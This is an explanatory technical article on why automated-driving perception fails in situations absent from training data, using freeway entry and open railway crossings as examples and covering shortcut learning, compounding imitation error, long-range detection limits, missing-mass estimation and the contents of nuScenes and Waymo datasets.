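# How driving perception fails in situations missing from its training data, and how to test for the gaps

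## What a driving system must perceive, and what counts as an unseen situation

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of a driver's work: watching the road, choosing a path and a speed, and steering and braking to follow them. The industry uses a scale from the engineering society SAE, which numbers the degrees of automation from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. A *Level 2* system is driver assistance that a human must supervise. A *Level 4* system, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, drives without a human within a set domain. The level number is a poor guide to how much of the driving a Level 2 car does. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised products, often called "L2++", that drive a whole city trip while the person behind the wheel only watches. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is one of these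 products.

An *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. SAE's definition, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), also covers the presence or absence of particular road features. A robotaxi confined to one city's surface streets doesn't need to enter a freeway until its operator adds freeways to the domain. It then needs to do so even if nobody has recorded enough driving data on ramps.

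### From sensor data to a plan

The older design is modular, a chain of separate programs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. In Nebot and Berrio Perez's description, a localisation step then works out where the car is on a map, and a perception module detects and classifies objects, estimates their speed and marks the drivable surface. A prediction module forecasts the next several seconds, a planning module picks a trajectory, and a control module turns the trajectory into steering and braking commands. *Perception* is thus the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its signals, and *planning* is the part that uses that description to choose the path and speed.

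Perception passes little information to planning. A detector typically outputs a box and a class name for each object, and Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that this drops scene context the later stages could have used. When five traffic cones in a slanting row close a ramp, the detector outputs five boxes marked "cone", none of which records the closure. Unless somebody writes a rule to infer the closure from the row, the planner has only five small obstacles with gaps between them.

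An *end-to-end model* is a single network, perception included, that is trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. These models vary widely in internal structure. CIL, an example in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), turns a camera image, a few measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly into an action, without describing the scene in between. UniAD, a much-studied research model, has recognisable stages for tracking, mapping and forecasting, but its developers designed them to support the final plan. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count both as end-to-end because they define the class by training aimed at the final driving behaviour, however much internal structure a model has.

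Commercial systems make the distinction even less clear. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to a single network to version 12 of its software, in 2024. Waymo's own account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a mixture in which a network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into both learned features and explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks the resulting trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warned that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells the alternative. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is greatly exaggerated.

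### What the systems learn from, and what a map adds

Perception networks learn mostly from labelled objects. Annotators draw a box around each car, pedestrian or cone in recorded images and laser scans, and pick its class from a predefined list. Training then adjusts the network until its output matches their labels.

End-to-end models learn mainly from recorded human driving. A car logs its camera images and its driver's actions, and the network learns to reproduce the driver's path from the images. This needs no annotators, so it scales to whole fleets, although UniAD and related models also use labels. However, a recording doesn't show why the driver acted that way. It also contains only one path where, as Guan and colleagues note, several might have been acceptable. Developers often then add reinforcement learning, much of it in simulation, to reward safe outcomes.

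The *training distribution* is the kinds of scenes in the training data and how often each occurs. A *coverage gap* is a kind of situation that is absent or nearly absent from those data. A scene is *in-distribution* when it resembles the training data, and *out-of-distribution* when it differs from them in a way that matters to the task. There are always more gaps because of the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Abrecht and colleagues, who work on safety at the supplier Bosch, say that some gap between the sampled data and the operational design domain will always remain.

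A model can learn the wrong rule even from data that cover a situation. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. The car's own motion is a well-known example. A car that has been going straight at 50 km/h will probably be doing the same a second later, and Guan and colleagues cite work in which models relied heavily on the car's motion instead of on their cameras.

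A prior map reduces what perception must work out. High-definition maps record lane geometry, signs and signals ahead of time, so the car can locate itself on the map instead of working out the road from scratch. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* describes a 50 mph sign that stands between a freeway and its exit lane. A human driver understands from context that the sign applies only to the exit lane. For vehicles confined to a small area, the operator can record this on the map and coordinate with the local authority on changes such as roadworks. But a map holds only what was there at the last update, so it can show where a railway crossing is but not whether a train is coming.

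### Ways of testing

*Open-loop testing* scores a plan against a recording. *Closed-loop testing* lets the system drive, so that its actions change what reaches its sensors next. The two can rank the same systems differently. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran sixteen hand-written planners on UniAD's perception in both kinds of test. The planner that stayed closest to the human path in the recordings, with an average error of 0.735 metres, scored 34.9 out of 100 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real drives as photorealistic scenes. Another planner had a larger average error, 0.871 metres, but scored 41.8 in the simulator.

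Many studies use a compromise called NAVSIM, which simulates a few seconds of the planned path in a real recording while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. Each planned path gets a *PDM score* from 0 to 100, which combines collisions, road exits, progress and comfort.

A *hold-out test* uses places, manoeuvres or objects that the testers kept out of training. A *paired test* runs the same scene twice with one feature changed, such as a crossing with its gates up and then down. A *novelty score* is meant to measure how much an input differs from the training data. A car could compute one as it drives, even in situations nobody anticipated.

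### Telling a perception failure from a planning failure

After a car with a modular system crashes, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was in the object list. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this the main advantage of the modular design, and *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, warns that validation gets harder without it. In an end-to-end model, perception passes a large array of learned numbers to planning, and nobody can read "gate, raised" from that array. Investigators have to infer a perception failure from the plan or from auxiliary outputs, which are the boxes, lane maps or sentences that some models produce alongside the path. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary tasks that developers use only in training from outputs that stay visible at run time. If a car's model has only the training kind, investigators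 can examine only its plan.

A bad plan has more than one possible cause. If a car drives into a row of cones, the network may never have represented the cones, or it may have represented them but given them no weight in planning. Look separated the two causes by freezing UniAD's perception and replacing its planner with substitutes. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. In 31 of them, the best substitute completed the route using the same perception outputs, so perception had supplied enough information to get through. The other 151 runs don't show whether perception or planning was at fault, because the substitute may have had failings of its own.

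Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, looked at auxiliary outputs instead. They found that in 95.9% of the simulated collisions of a model called DiffusionDrive, the model's own detections included the other car. The criterion was fairly lenient, since the detections had to recover the car only half the time or more at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Even so, the result suggests that most collisions with ordinary cars were due to planning.

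But both experiments concern cars, perhaps the most familiar objects in driving datasets, so we can't learn much from them about railway gates. If "railway gate" is not on a model's class list, the model's failure to report one is no evidence either way.

A correct auxiliary output does not prove much either. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) froze a planner and had a separate vision-language model, a network that describes images in words, report the traffic light, the stop line and the free distance ahead in each scene. They then fed these facts to two learned components that could alter the choice of path, and found no detectable benefit from either. So a car might output "crossing ahead, gates open" without using that information to choose its path.

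### Three ways to be unseen

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give "unseen" an exact meaning. Let $x$ be the sensor input, $y$ its correct label, and $P_D$ the distribution of the training data. A new observation is a corner case when

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

I think this definition is useful because it refers to a dataset rather than to how odd a scene looks to people.

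Something stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough examples of it. An earlier taxonomy listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that operate only in traffic jams. A situation on the road can be new, relative to the training data, in at least three ways.

A situation can be unseen because it contains a new object or structure. Electric scooters are the standard example. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets lack them, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Such an error is not always harmful. In another of their examples, a network mistakes an unknown sign that requires stopping for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops.

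**A new manoeuvre among familiar objects.** A system may have trained on millions of cars, lane markings and signs but no recordings of a car joining a freeway. This can be a perception gap as well as a planning gap, because a manoeuvre changes which parts of the scene matter, and at what distance. If no recorded path ever depended on a car far behind, imitation alone does little to train an end-to-end model to represent that car. There is a better case for calling it only a planning gap in a modular system, where a good car detector may still work on a ramp. Schmidt and colleagues lean towards the planning view, since they treat some unseen scenarios as partly a matter of behaviour and their definition covers single samples, not sequences.

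**Familiar parts in a new combination.** Cones and on-ramps are common, but cones across an on-ramp may appear nowhere in the training data. Whether this counts as a perception problem depends on what perception has to deliver. Detecting every cone is enough if the output is a list of objects, but a description of the road must also include that the ramp is closed. Collecting more data seems least likely to help with new combinations, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. A hundred kinds of thing make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

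Fog, glare and a dirty lens alter the whole image without putting anything new on the road, and Schmidt and colleagues class them separately.

### Freeway entry, and a railway crossing with open gates

Two ordinary situations illustrate these distinctions. Human drivers handle both without much thought, but each requires perceiving several separate things, and a map can supply only some of that information.

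| Situation | What the system must perceive | What a prior map can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway entry | Ramp geometry: the curve, the slope, which lane leads to the freeway | Nearly all of it |
| Freeway entry | The end of the merging lane | Its usual position, but not a change since the last update |
| Freeway entry | Fast traffic far behind, and its closing speed | Nothing |
| Freeway entry | Closure signs, barriers or cones | Only closures that someone has reported |
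| Railway crossing | That it is a crossing at all: rails in the road surface, warning signs, a stop line | Its position |
| Railway crossing | The state of the lights and gates | Where they stand, but not their state |
| Railway crossing | An approaching train, from either side | Nothing |
| Railway crossing | Room for the whole car beyond the tracks | The road layout, but not the queue |

Merging from the ramp is unusual because the entering car must detect vehicles far behind it. Suppose a freeway car is doing 110 km/h and the entering car 60. The gap between them closes by almost 14 metres every second, so a freeway car 80 metres back draws level in under six seconds if neither driver changes speed. Low-speed city driving seldom depends on anything that far behind. Seyam and colleagues checked detections between 5 and 35 metres, which would exclude a car 80 metres back.

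The open crossing poses a different problem because a system can miss it completely and still drive correctly. With the gates up, the lights off and no train coming, a driver who has checked the line may drive straight over, much as on any other stretch of road. The recorded path may then show little sign of the crossing, so a model with no representation of it may score perfectly on an open-loop test.

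The error shows up when something else changes, such as when the traffic ahead stops just past the rails. Pulling up close behind the last car then leaves the system's own vehicle on the tracks, though it is the right thing to do almost everywhere else.

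## Why missing examples make perception unreliable

A network trained on recorded driving still produces an output for a scene unlike anything in the recordings. Four mechanisms make that output unreliable, and the most basic follows from the quantity that training minimises.

### Training on average error

To train a perception network, developers adjust its weights until its average error over $n$ labelled examples is small:

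$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ measures how far its output $f(x_i)$ lies from the label $y_i$. With enough examples, this average approximates the expected error over the training distribution $P_D$:

$$R(f) = \int \ell\big(f(x), y\big)\, P_D(x, y)\, dx\, dy.$$

Where $P_D$ is zero, the product inside the integral is zero whatever the network outputs. Suppose two networks agree on every scene in the training distribution, but at an open railway crossing one outputs "crossing" and the other "plain road". Their training error is identical, so training gives no reason to prefer the right one. Which one the developers get depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and how the network extends patterns from similar scenes. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network can predict correctly on an input it has never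 seen, but a steady supply of unseen inputs makes mistakes more likely.

Rare scenes have a milder version of the same problem. If one example in 10,000 shows a freeway ramp, and errors are otherwise equal, halving the error on ramps lowers the total by 0.005%. A tiny improvement on ordinary streets lowers it more. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard loss functions weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers multiply how often a situation occurs by how bad the outcome would be. Developers can correct this by giving dangerous cases more weight or by repeating them, but only for situations they have examples of.

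A dataset can also stay imbalanced after an attempt to balance it. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. He set quotas for left turns, right turns and driving straight on at junctions. But each 30-second recording consisted mostly of the approach to the junction and the road after it, so 89% of the five-frame snippets used for training showed straight driving, about 6% left turns and 5% right turns. Late in training, the error on left turns was about 2.6 times the error on straight driving. Turning involves larger steering movements, so the shortage of examples may not explain the whole difference. Even so, when a dataset has been balanced by recording, it is worth checking the balance by frame as well.

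Missing labels can do more harm than missing scenes. Distant objects are hard for annotators to box because they return few or no laser points. *Far3Det* (2022), a study of long-range detection, checked 50 frames from each of several well-known datasets for missing boxes beyond 50 metres, and found that a cleaned-up subset of one dataset had better labels than the originals. Detector training commonly treats anything without a box as background, so if a car 80 metres away is visible in the image but has no box, training pushes the network to ignore it.

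### A fixed list of classes

A detector can only choose from the classes that annotators used to label its training data. The nuScenes dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019) has bounding boxes for 23 classes, and its detection task uses 10 of them, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). The Waymo Open Dataset scores detectors on three classes (vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist), none of which covers a railway gate.

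Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which converts a raw score $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 100%, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. They also depend only on the differences between the scores. If the scores for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian are 6, 1 and 0, the vehicle class gets 99.1%. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 give the same result, although such low scores may mean that the object hardly resembles any of the classes. High confidence therefore means only that one known class scored well above the others, which is a reason to be cautious about using confidence as a warning signal.

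Many detectors can label a region as none of the known classes, either because they have a background class or because they score each class separately. These detectors may miss a new object entirely instead of mislabeling it as a familiar one. The harm depends on the object. For example, the planner needs a lowered gate in its object list, but leaving out a raised one does little harm.

Broad classes can lose information even about objects that are on the list. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) presents a highway dataset from Princeton University and the truck-automation company Torc Robotics. Its annotators used 85 classes, which the developers merged into nine. One of the nine, "road obstructions", includes cones, potholes and lost cargo. A detector that learns the nine classes can locate a cone perfectly, but its output doesn't distinguish a cone closing a ramp from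 a crate that fell off a lorry.

An end-to-end model may have no class list, so it isn't forced to label a gate as a pedestrian. But it may still not distinguish a raised gate from a lamp post if drivers in the training recordings behaved the same way near both.

### Shortcuts

A model can also have examples of a situation and learn the wrong thing from them. If 50 of 10,000 labelled scenes contain a railway crossing, and the gates are down in 48 of those, a network that reports a crossing whenever it detects a lowered gate is wrong on only two scenes, which makes it 99.98% accurate. To get those two right, it would have to learn what rails, warning signs and stop lines look like. Rails are thin and the camera views them at a shallow angle, so a striped arm across the road is easier to detect. Once the network relies on the gate, training has almost no error left to reduce, and the network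 still labels a crossing with raised gates as plain road.

The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect this kind of imbalance because cars spend longer at closed crossings than at open ones. A car that waits at a lowered gate for one minute records sixty seconds of it, while a car that drives over an open crossing may record only five seconds. Equal numbers of visits would then give twelve times as many frames with the gate down as with it up. Some developers remove long stops from their data, which would shrink the imbalance.

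One example is ChauffeurNet, a learned planner from Waymo that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a drawn, top-down map on which a separate perception system marked traffic lights and other road users. The map also showed the car's own recent positions. Bansal and colleagues explain that a network with this input can learn to stop at a stop sign only if the recent positions already show braking. This cue works in the recordings because the human driver has always begun to brake. When the network itself drives, nobody has begun to brake, so the car never stops.

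The researchers hid the past positions in half of the training examples, so the network had to find other cues. They then ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn on the map, and the final model behaved correctly every time. Deleting a stop sign from a drawn map is easy, but a paired test of a model that uses camera images needs a simulator or convincing image editing.

The repair worked because the developers knew which cue to hide. For railway crossings, developers could similarly mask the gate arm in half of the crossing images, but they would first have to suspect that the model relies on it. The usual test score would not reveal this reliance, because test scenes from the same recordings contain the same imbalance.

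### Errors that build up over time

A car that steers slightly too far left gets a slightly unusual view of the lane, and may then steer worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Call the human expert's way of driving $\pi^*$ and the learned imitation $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability per step that the imitation departs from the expert in situations the expert would be in, and let $J$ be the total cost of driving for $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1. Then

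$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square comes from a simple sum. At any step $t$, the chance of a first mistake is at most $\varepsilon$. That mistake may take the car somewhere no driver in the recordings ever was, and in the worst case every step from then on goes wrong too, which costs up to $T - t + 1$. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

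Kieto's network makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it would average 0.12 mistakes a minute if mistakes didn't affect later steps. The bound is 144 for the same minute. For a five-second merge, or 100 decisions, the average would be 0.01 and the bound would be 1.

This is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that there are problems in which the cost really does grow this fast, but a car in a wide, empty lane is probably not one of them. They also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert labels every situation the learner got into with the action the expert would have taken, and the developers add these examples to the dataset and train again. After enough rounds, the bound for the best of the resulting policies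 becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any one policy can reach on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to time. Otherwise, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the cost may again grow with the square of time. Freeway entry includes both kinds of mistake. A drift of 20 centimetres on the ramp is easy to correct, but after a car has pulled out 15 metres in front of a lorry that is 10 m/s faster, even an expert has only a second and a half to avoid a collision.

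Later theory makes the quadratic law look less universal. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that without extra assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in error, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) got linear growth from recordings alone by assuming, among other things, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and that the model can represent the expert exactly. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. This result covers imitators that respond smoothly and without randomness. Planning several actions at a time can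 avoid the problem, and so can expert data spread widely enough around the ideal path. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings have little spread.

Developers can create some of the missing examples artificially. Bansal and colleagues shifted the car in recorded drives by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They then started several versions of the model off-centre on a curved road, in 20 simulated variations. The version trained by plain imitation recovered in none of them, while every version trained on the shifted examples recovered at the lower starting speeds. Two versions that also had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and put less weight on imitation, recovered in all 20. Yet the plain imitation version had a smaller error against the recordings than the best of these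 versions, so developers relying on an open-loop test would have chosen the worse model.

Open-loop imitation is still the most common way to train end-to-end driving models, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), but training on a model's own driving has become more practical. DAgger needs an expert available to supply corrections. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), which predicts road users' paths, instead lets the model drift from the recorded path and then uses that path as the correction. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrained openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, partly on its own drives through digital reconstructions of real roads.

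None of this closes a coverage gap by itself. A model in closed-loop training drifts only into situations it can reach from where it starts, so a car that starts every run on a city street will not drift onto a freeway ramp. Both error rates, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_N$, are averages over collected situations. If those include no ramps, a low value is no evidence of how the model performs on ramps.

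### How far back a merging car must detect traffic

In freeway entry, a gap in the data can consist of nothing more exotic than an ordinary car at an unusual distance. Suppose a car leaves the ramp at speed $v_0$ and accelerates at a constant rate $a$ until it matches the freeway traffic at speed $v_f$. This takes $(v_f - v_0)/a$ seconds. Meanwhile a freeway car behind it, which keeps its speed, gains $(v_f - v_0)^2/2a$ metres. If the entering driver wants a time gap $\tau$ to remain at the end, the other car must start at least this far back:

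$$d = \frac{(v_f - v_0)^2}{2a} + \tau v_f.$$

An entering car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 5 seconds to match traffic moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). In that time it covers 125 metres and the car behind covers 150, so the car behind gains 25 metres. A two-second gap at 30 m/s adds another 60 metres, so perception has to detect the car behind from about 85 metres away. If the entering car starts at 10 m/s, for instance after a tight curve, it needs 10 seconds, the car behind gains 100 metres, and the required detection distance is 160 metres. From a standstill at the end of the ramp, that distance is 285 metres.

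These figures are low in one respect, because they allow no time to measure the other car's speed. Each second of watching before the car accelerates adds 10 metres in the first case and 20 in the second. But freeway drivers often slow down or change lanes to let someone in, and many people accept a gap of one second, which saves 30 metres.

Labels in urban datasets hardly reach that far. Ghilotti and colleagues compared 18 earlier datasets with their own and put the usual limit at 70 to 100 metres from the car. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives a radius of 75 metres for the laser-scan labels in the Waymo Open Dataset, so a car 85 metres back is outside it. *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection* (2024) gives the scoring limits in the table below. Models can have a shorter range than their data. *Improving Distant 3D Object Detection Using 2D Box Supervision*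 (2024) notes that the official nuScenes version of BEVFormer, a widely used camera model, covers only 51.2 metres in each direction.

| Dataset | Usable range behind the car, per Ghilotti and colleagues | Known limit of labels or scoring | Enough for 85 m? | Enough for 160 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None (70 m ahead only) | – | No | No |
| Waymo Open | 100 m | Labels to 75 m, scoring to about 80 m | No | No |
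| nuScenes | 100 m | – | Barely | No |
| Argoverse 2 | 250 m | Scoring to 150 m | Yes | Not in the scoring |
| MAN TruckScenes | 226 m | – | Yes | Yes |
| TruckDrive | 400 m | Labels to 400 m | Yes | Yes |

All of these are public research datasets. Companies also have private recordings, which may reach further.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately removed all highway segments from ChauffeurNet's training data because highway driving requires a longer range than the model had. Its map covered 80 by 80 metres, reaching 64 metres ahead of the car, 16 behind and 40 to each side. They also report a merging problem at T-junctions and on turns from a high-speed road. Crossing traffic at 15 m/s covers 40 metres in under three seconds, which leaves little time to judge a gap between cars. On a freeway ramp, 16 metres of rear view would have given 1.6 seconds of warning of a car coming up from behind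 10 m/s faster.

Since then, sensors and labels have improved more than models. Many models represent the surroundings as a grid seen from above. At a fixed cell size, doubling the range quadruples the number of cells. When Ghilotti and colleagues extended UniAD's range from 50 to 250 metres, they had to fit an area of 250 by 250 metres into 200 by 200 cells to save memory. Each cell was then 1.25 metres wide, which they found too coarse to measure collisions meaningfully.

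They also trained existing detectors on the new long-range data. Far3D, which uses only cameras, had an average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, where higher is better) of 35.5% within 50 metres, 11.1% from 50 to 150 metres and 0.3% from 150 to 250 metres. BEVFusion, which adds lidar, scored 32.3%, 22.8% and 22.7% over the same ranges. The camera model can thus barely detect a car 160 metres back, even though its training data included distant cars. More examples alone won't solve this, because a distant car covers few pixels and the models shrink the images before processing them.

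### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers cannot list what their data lack, but they can estimate how often it will turn up. The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) says worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. They wanted the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation is of a type that the sample doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate is

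$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ the number of types that occur exactly once.

Types seen once matter because they are the only ones that would disappear from the sample if we removed a single observation. If we remove one of the $n$ observations at random, the chance that its type is new relative to the rest is therefore $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once.

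Suppose developers sort 10,000 recorded scenes into types and find 40 types that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next scene will be a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If each scene lasts 20 seconds, as in nuScenes, an hour of driving contains 180 scenes, so a car would meet a new type about once every 83 minutes.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly register this. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split accuracy into a part from well-covered types and a part from the rest:

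$$\text{Acc} = (1 - B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{covered}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}},$$

where $B$ is the probability of meeting a poorly covered type. With $B$ at 0.4% and an accuracy of 99% on covered types, a system that fails on every single new type still scores 98.6%.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Freeway entries may be common in a dataset that has only one at night, in rain, with a lorry behind. Pal and colleagues tested their method on data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 78 types by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, the estimated share of poorly covered situations rose, although the data were the same. With still finer types, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. That percentage doesn't apply to driving, but finer types will have a similar effect in any field.

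The observations also have to be independent, and frames from the same video are not. If a car takes five seconds to pass an unusual crossing and records ten frames a second, the crossing appears in 50 frames. If developers count frames, the crossing no longer counts as a type seen once, and the estimate falls towards zero. They should instead count separate encounters, ideally from separate drives.

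The estimate fails completely when the domain changes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states the assumption behind it, that all samples come from one unknown distribution. Suppose the 10,000 scenes come from a city fleet, and the operator then allows the cars onto freeways for a share $\alpha$ of their scenes. The missing mass becomes

$$M_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,M_{\text{city}} + \alpha\,M_{\text{freeway}},$$

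where $M_{\text{freeway}}$ is the share of freeway scenes whose type never occurred in the city. If that is all of them and $\alpha$ is 10%, the result is 0.9 × 0.4% + 10%, or about 10.4%, which is 26 times the old estimate. If half of the freeway scenes resemble something in the city data, it is still 5.4%. The city recordings could not have warned anyone, because a freeway type that nobody has recorded is not among the types seen once. An operator therefore needs a new sample from the freeways, with human drivers at the wheel, before the estimate means anything there.

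### Whether a model can build new scenes from familiar parts

There is a serious argument that this counting exaggerates the problem, because new scenes consist mostly of parts the model has already seen. Human drivers cope with an unfamiliar junction because they know lanes, kerbs and other cars, and a good model should be able to combine known parts in the same way.

Arithmetic supports the argument. Ten features of a road scene with five values each make 9.8 million combinations but only 50 separate values. No fleet will record every combination, and yet automated cars do drive through combinations they have never met. So they must be generalising across parts to a considerable extent. If the right output is a sum of separate contributions,

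$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_{10}(x_{10}),$$

and the model has learned it in this form, then data that cover the 50 values can be enough.

Kieto's experiment gives the argument some support. He trained his network in two simulated towns, and it then drove in a third with a different road layout. He reports observing this but did not measure it. There was also no other traffic, and the network received the centre line of the lane ahead from the simulator's map. During data collection, the simulator had also drawn green guide points on the road, where the camera could record them. The network therefore had to combine only lane following and turns, with most of the geometry supplied.

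A familiar part carries over only if it looks roughly the same in the new scene. A car in the next lane looks much the same on a city street and a freeway, but a car 160 metres back may look different from the cars in the training data. Ghilotti and colleagues took a lidar model trained to pick out moving objects in KITTI and tested it on TruckDrive, where it scored 0.6 out of 100 at long range. After training on TruckDrive, it scored 8.3. Distance wasn't the only change, because the two datasets use different lidars, but moving vehicles were certainly in the original training data.

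Composition also requires the model to have learned a separate representation of each part. If a network recognises crossings by the lowered gate, it may have no separate representation of the rails or warning signs to reuse when the gate is up.

The meaning of some scenes depends on how the objects are arranged. For example, a ramp is closed if cones stand across it but open if they run along its edge. A model that only adds separate contributions from "cone" and "ramp" can't distinguish the two. A large network can represent the difference, but if the training data contain only cones along the edge, a network that ignores the arrangement has the same training error as one that uses it.

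For freeway entry, this suggests that a model trained in the city should handle the lane markings and nearby cars, but will probably have trouble with closures and with fast traffic far behind. The open railway crossing is harder to predict, because a familiar part of the scene can have a different meaning there. In a city with trams, cars drive along rails and queue on them all day. A model trained in such a city has learned from many examples to treat rails as road surface where cars can stop.

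## What driving datasets contain and what they lack

Much academic work on driving perception relies on a few public datasets, and nuScenes is among the most common. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours in total, recorded in Boston and Singapore. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), the developers had robotaxis in mind, so they recorded dense urban streets and mapped the driving areas in advance. That purpose gave them little reason to include freeway ramps or rural railway crossings.

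### Ranking the contents of nuScenes

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, mainly study whether driving models act on the reasoning they write out. For this they built KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of unusual driving. To decide what counts as unusual, they took nuScenes as the reference for ordinary driving and ranked its contents by frequency.

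The method is simple. Sort the types of scene from the most to the least common, with shares $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and find the smallest $k$ for which

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.8.$$

Every type after rank $k$ belongs to the long tail. About 88% of nuScenes scenes are from daytime, so daytime alone passes the threshold and night falls in the long tail. Driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres, and the rest include overtaking and changing lanes.

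The threshold is a convention, and it groups very different things together. Night counts as "long-tail" at 12%, though that is still around 120 scenes. A manoeuvre with no examples gets no rank, because the method can only sort what is in the data.

The highest speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h, according to the same paper. The entering car in the earlier worked example left the ramp at 72 km/h and had to reach 108 km/h. The top speed alone therefore shows that nuScenes has no merge into free-flowing freeway traffic.

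KITScenes LongTail fills part of this gap. Its 1,000 scenarios come from roads around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, and include overtaking and lane changes above 100 km/h. The scenario types that Wagner and colleagues describe do not include freeway entry. The clips are also short for covering one, since they last nine seconds and leave the model five seconds to plan. At the acceleration assumed earlier, a car that leaves a tight ramp at 36 km/h needs ten seconds to reach 108 km/h.

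### How Waymo searched for rare driving

Waymo has far more driving to choose from. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selected 4,021 segments of rare situations for public release. At 20 seconds each, the segments total 22.3 hours, although the paper gives about 12.

The search began with automatic filters. Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with detected objects, their tracks and predicted movements, and map features. The developers wrote rules that used these labels and added a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. The rules sorted driving into 11 categories, such as construction, cut-ins and debris. The criteria at least partly cover both running examples, with one for "lane merging maneuvers on freeway" and another for interactions with rails and cable cars at intersections.

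Xu and colleagues then measured how much the filters keep, using a recent set of logs:

| Stage | Miles left | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic filters | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review, which keeps 30% | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

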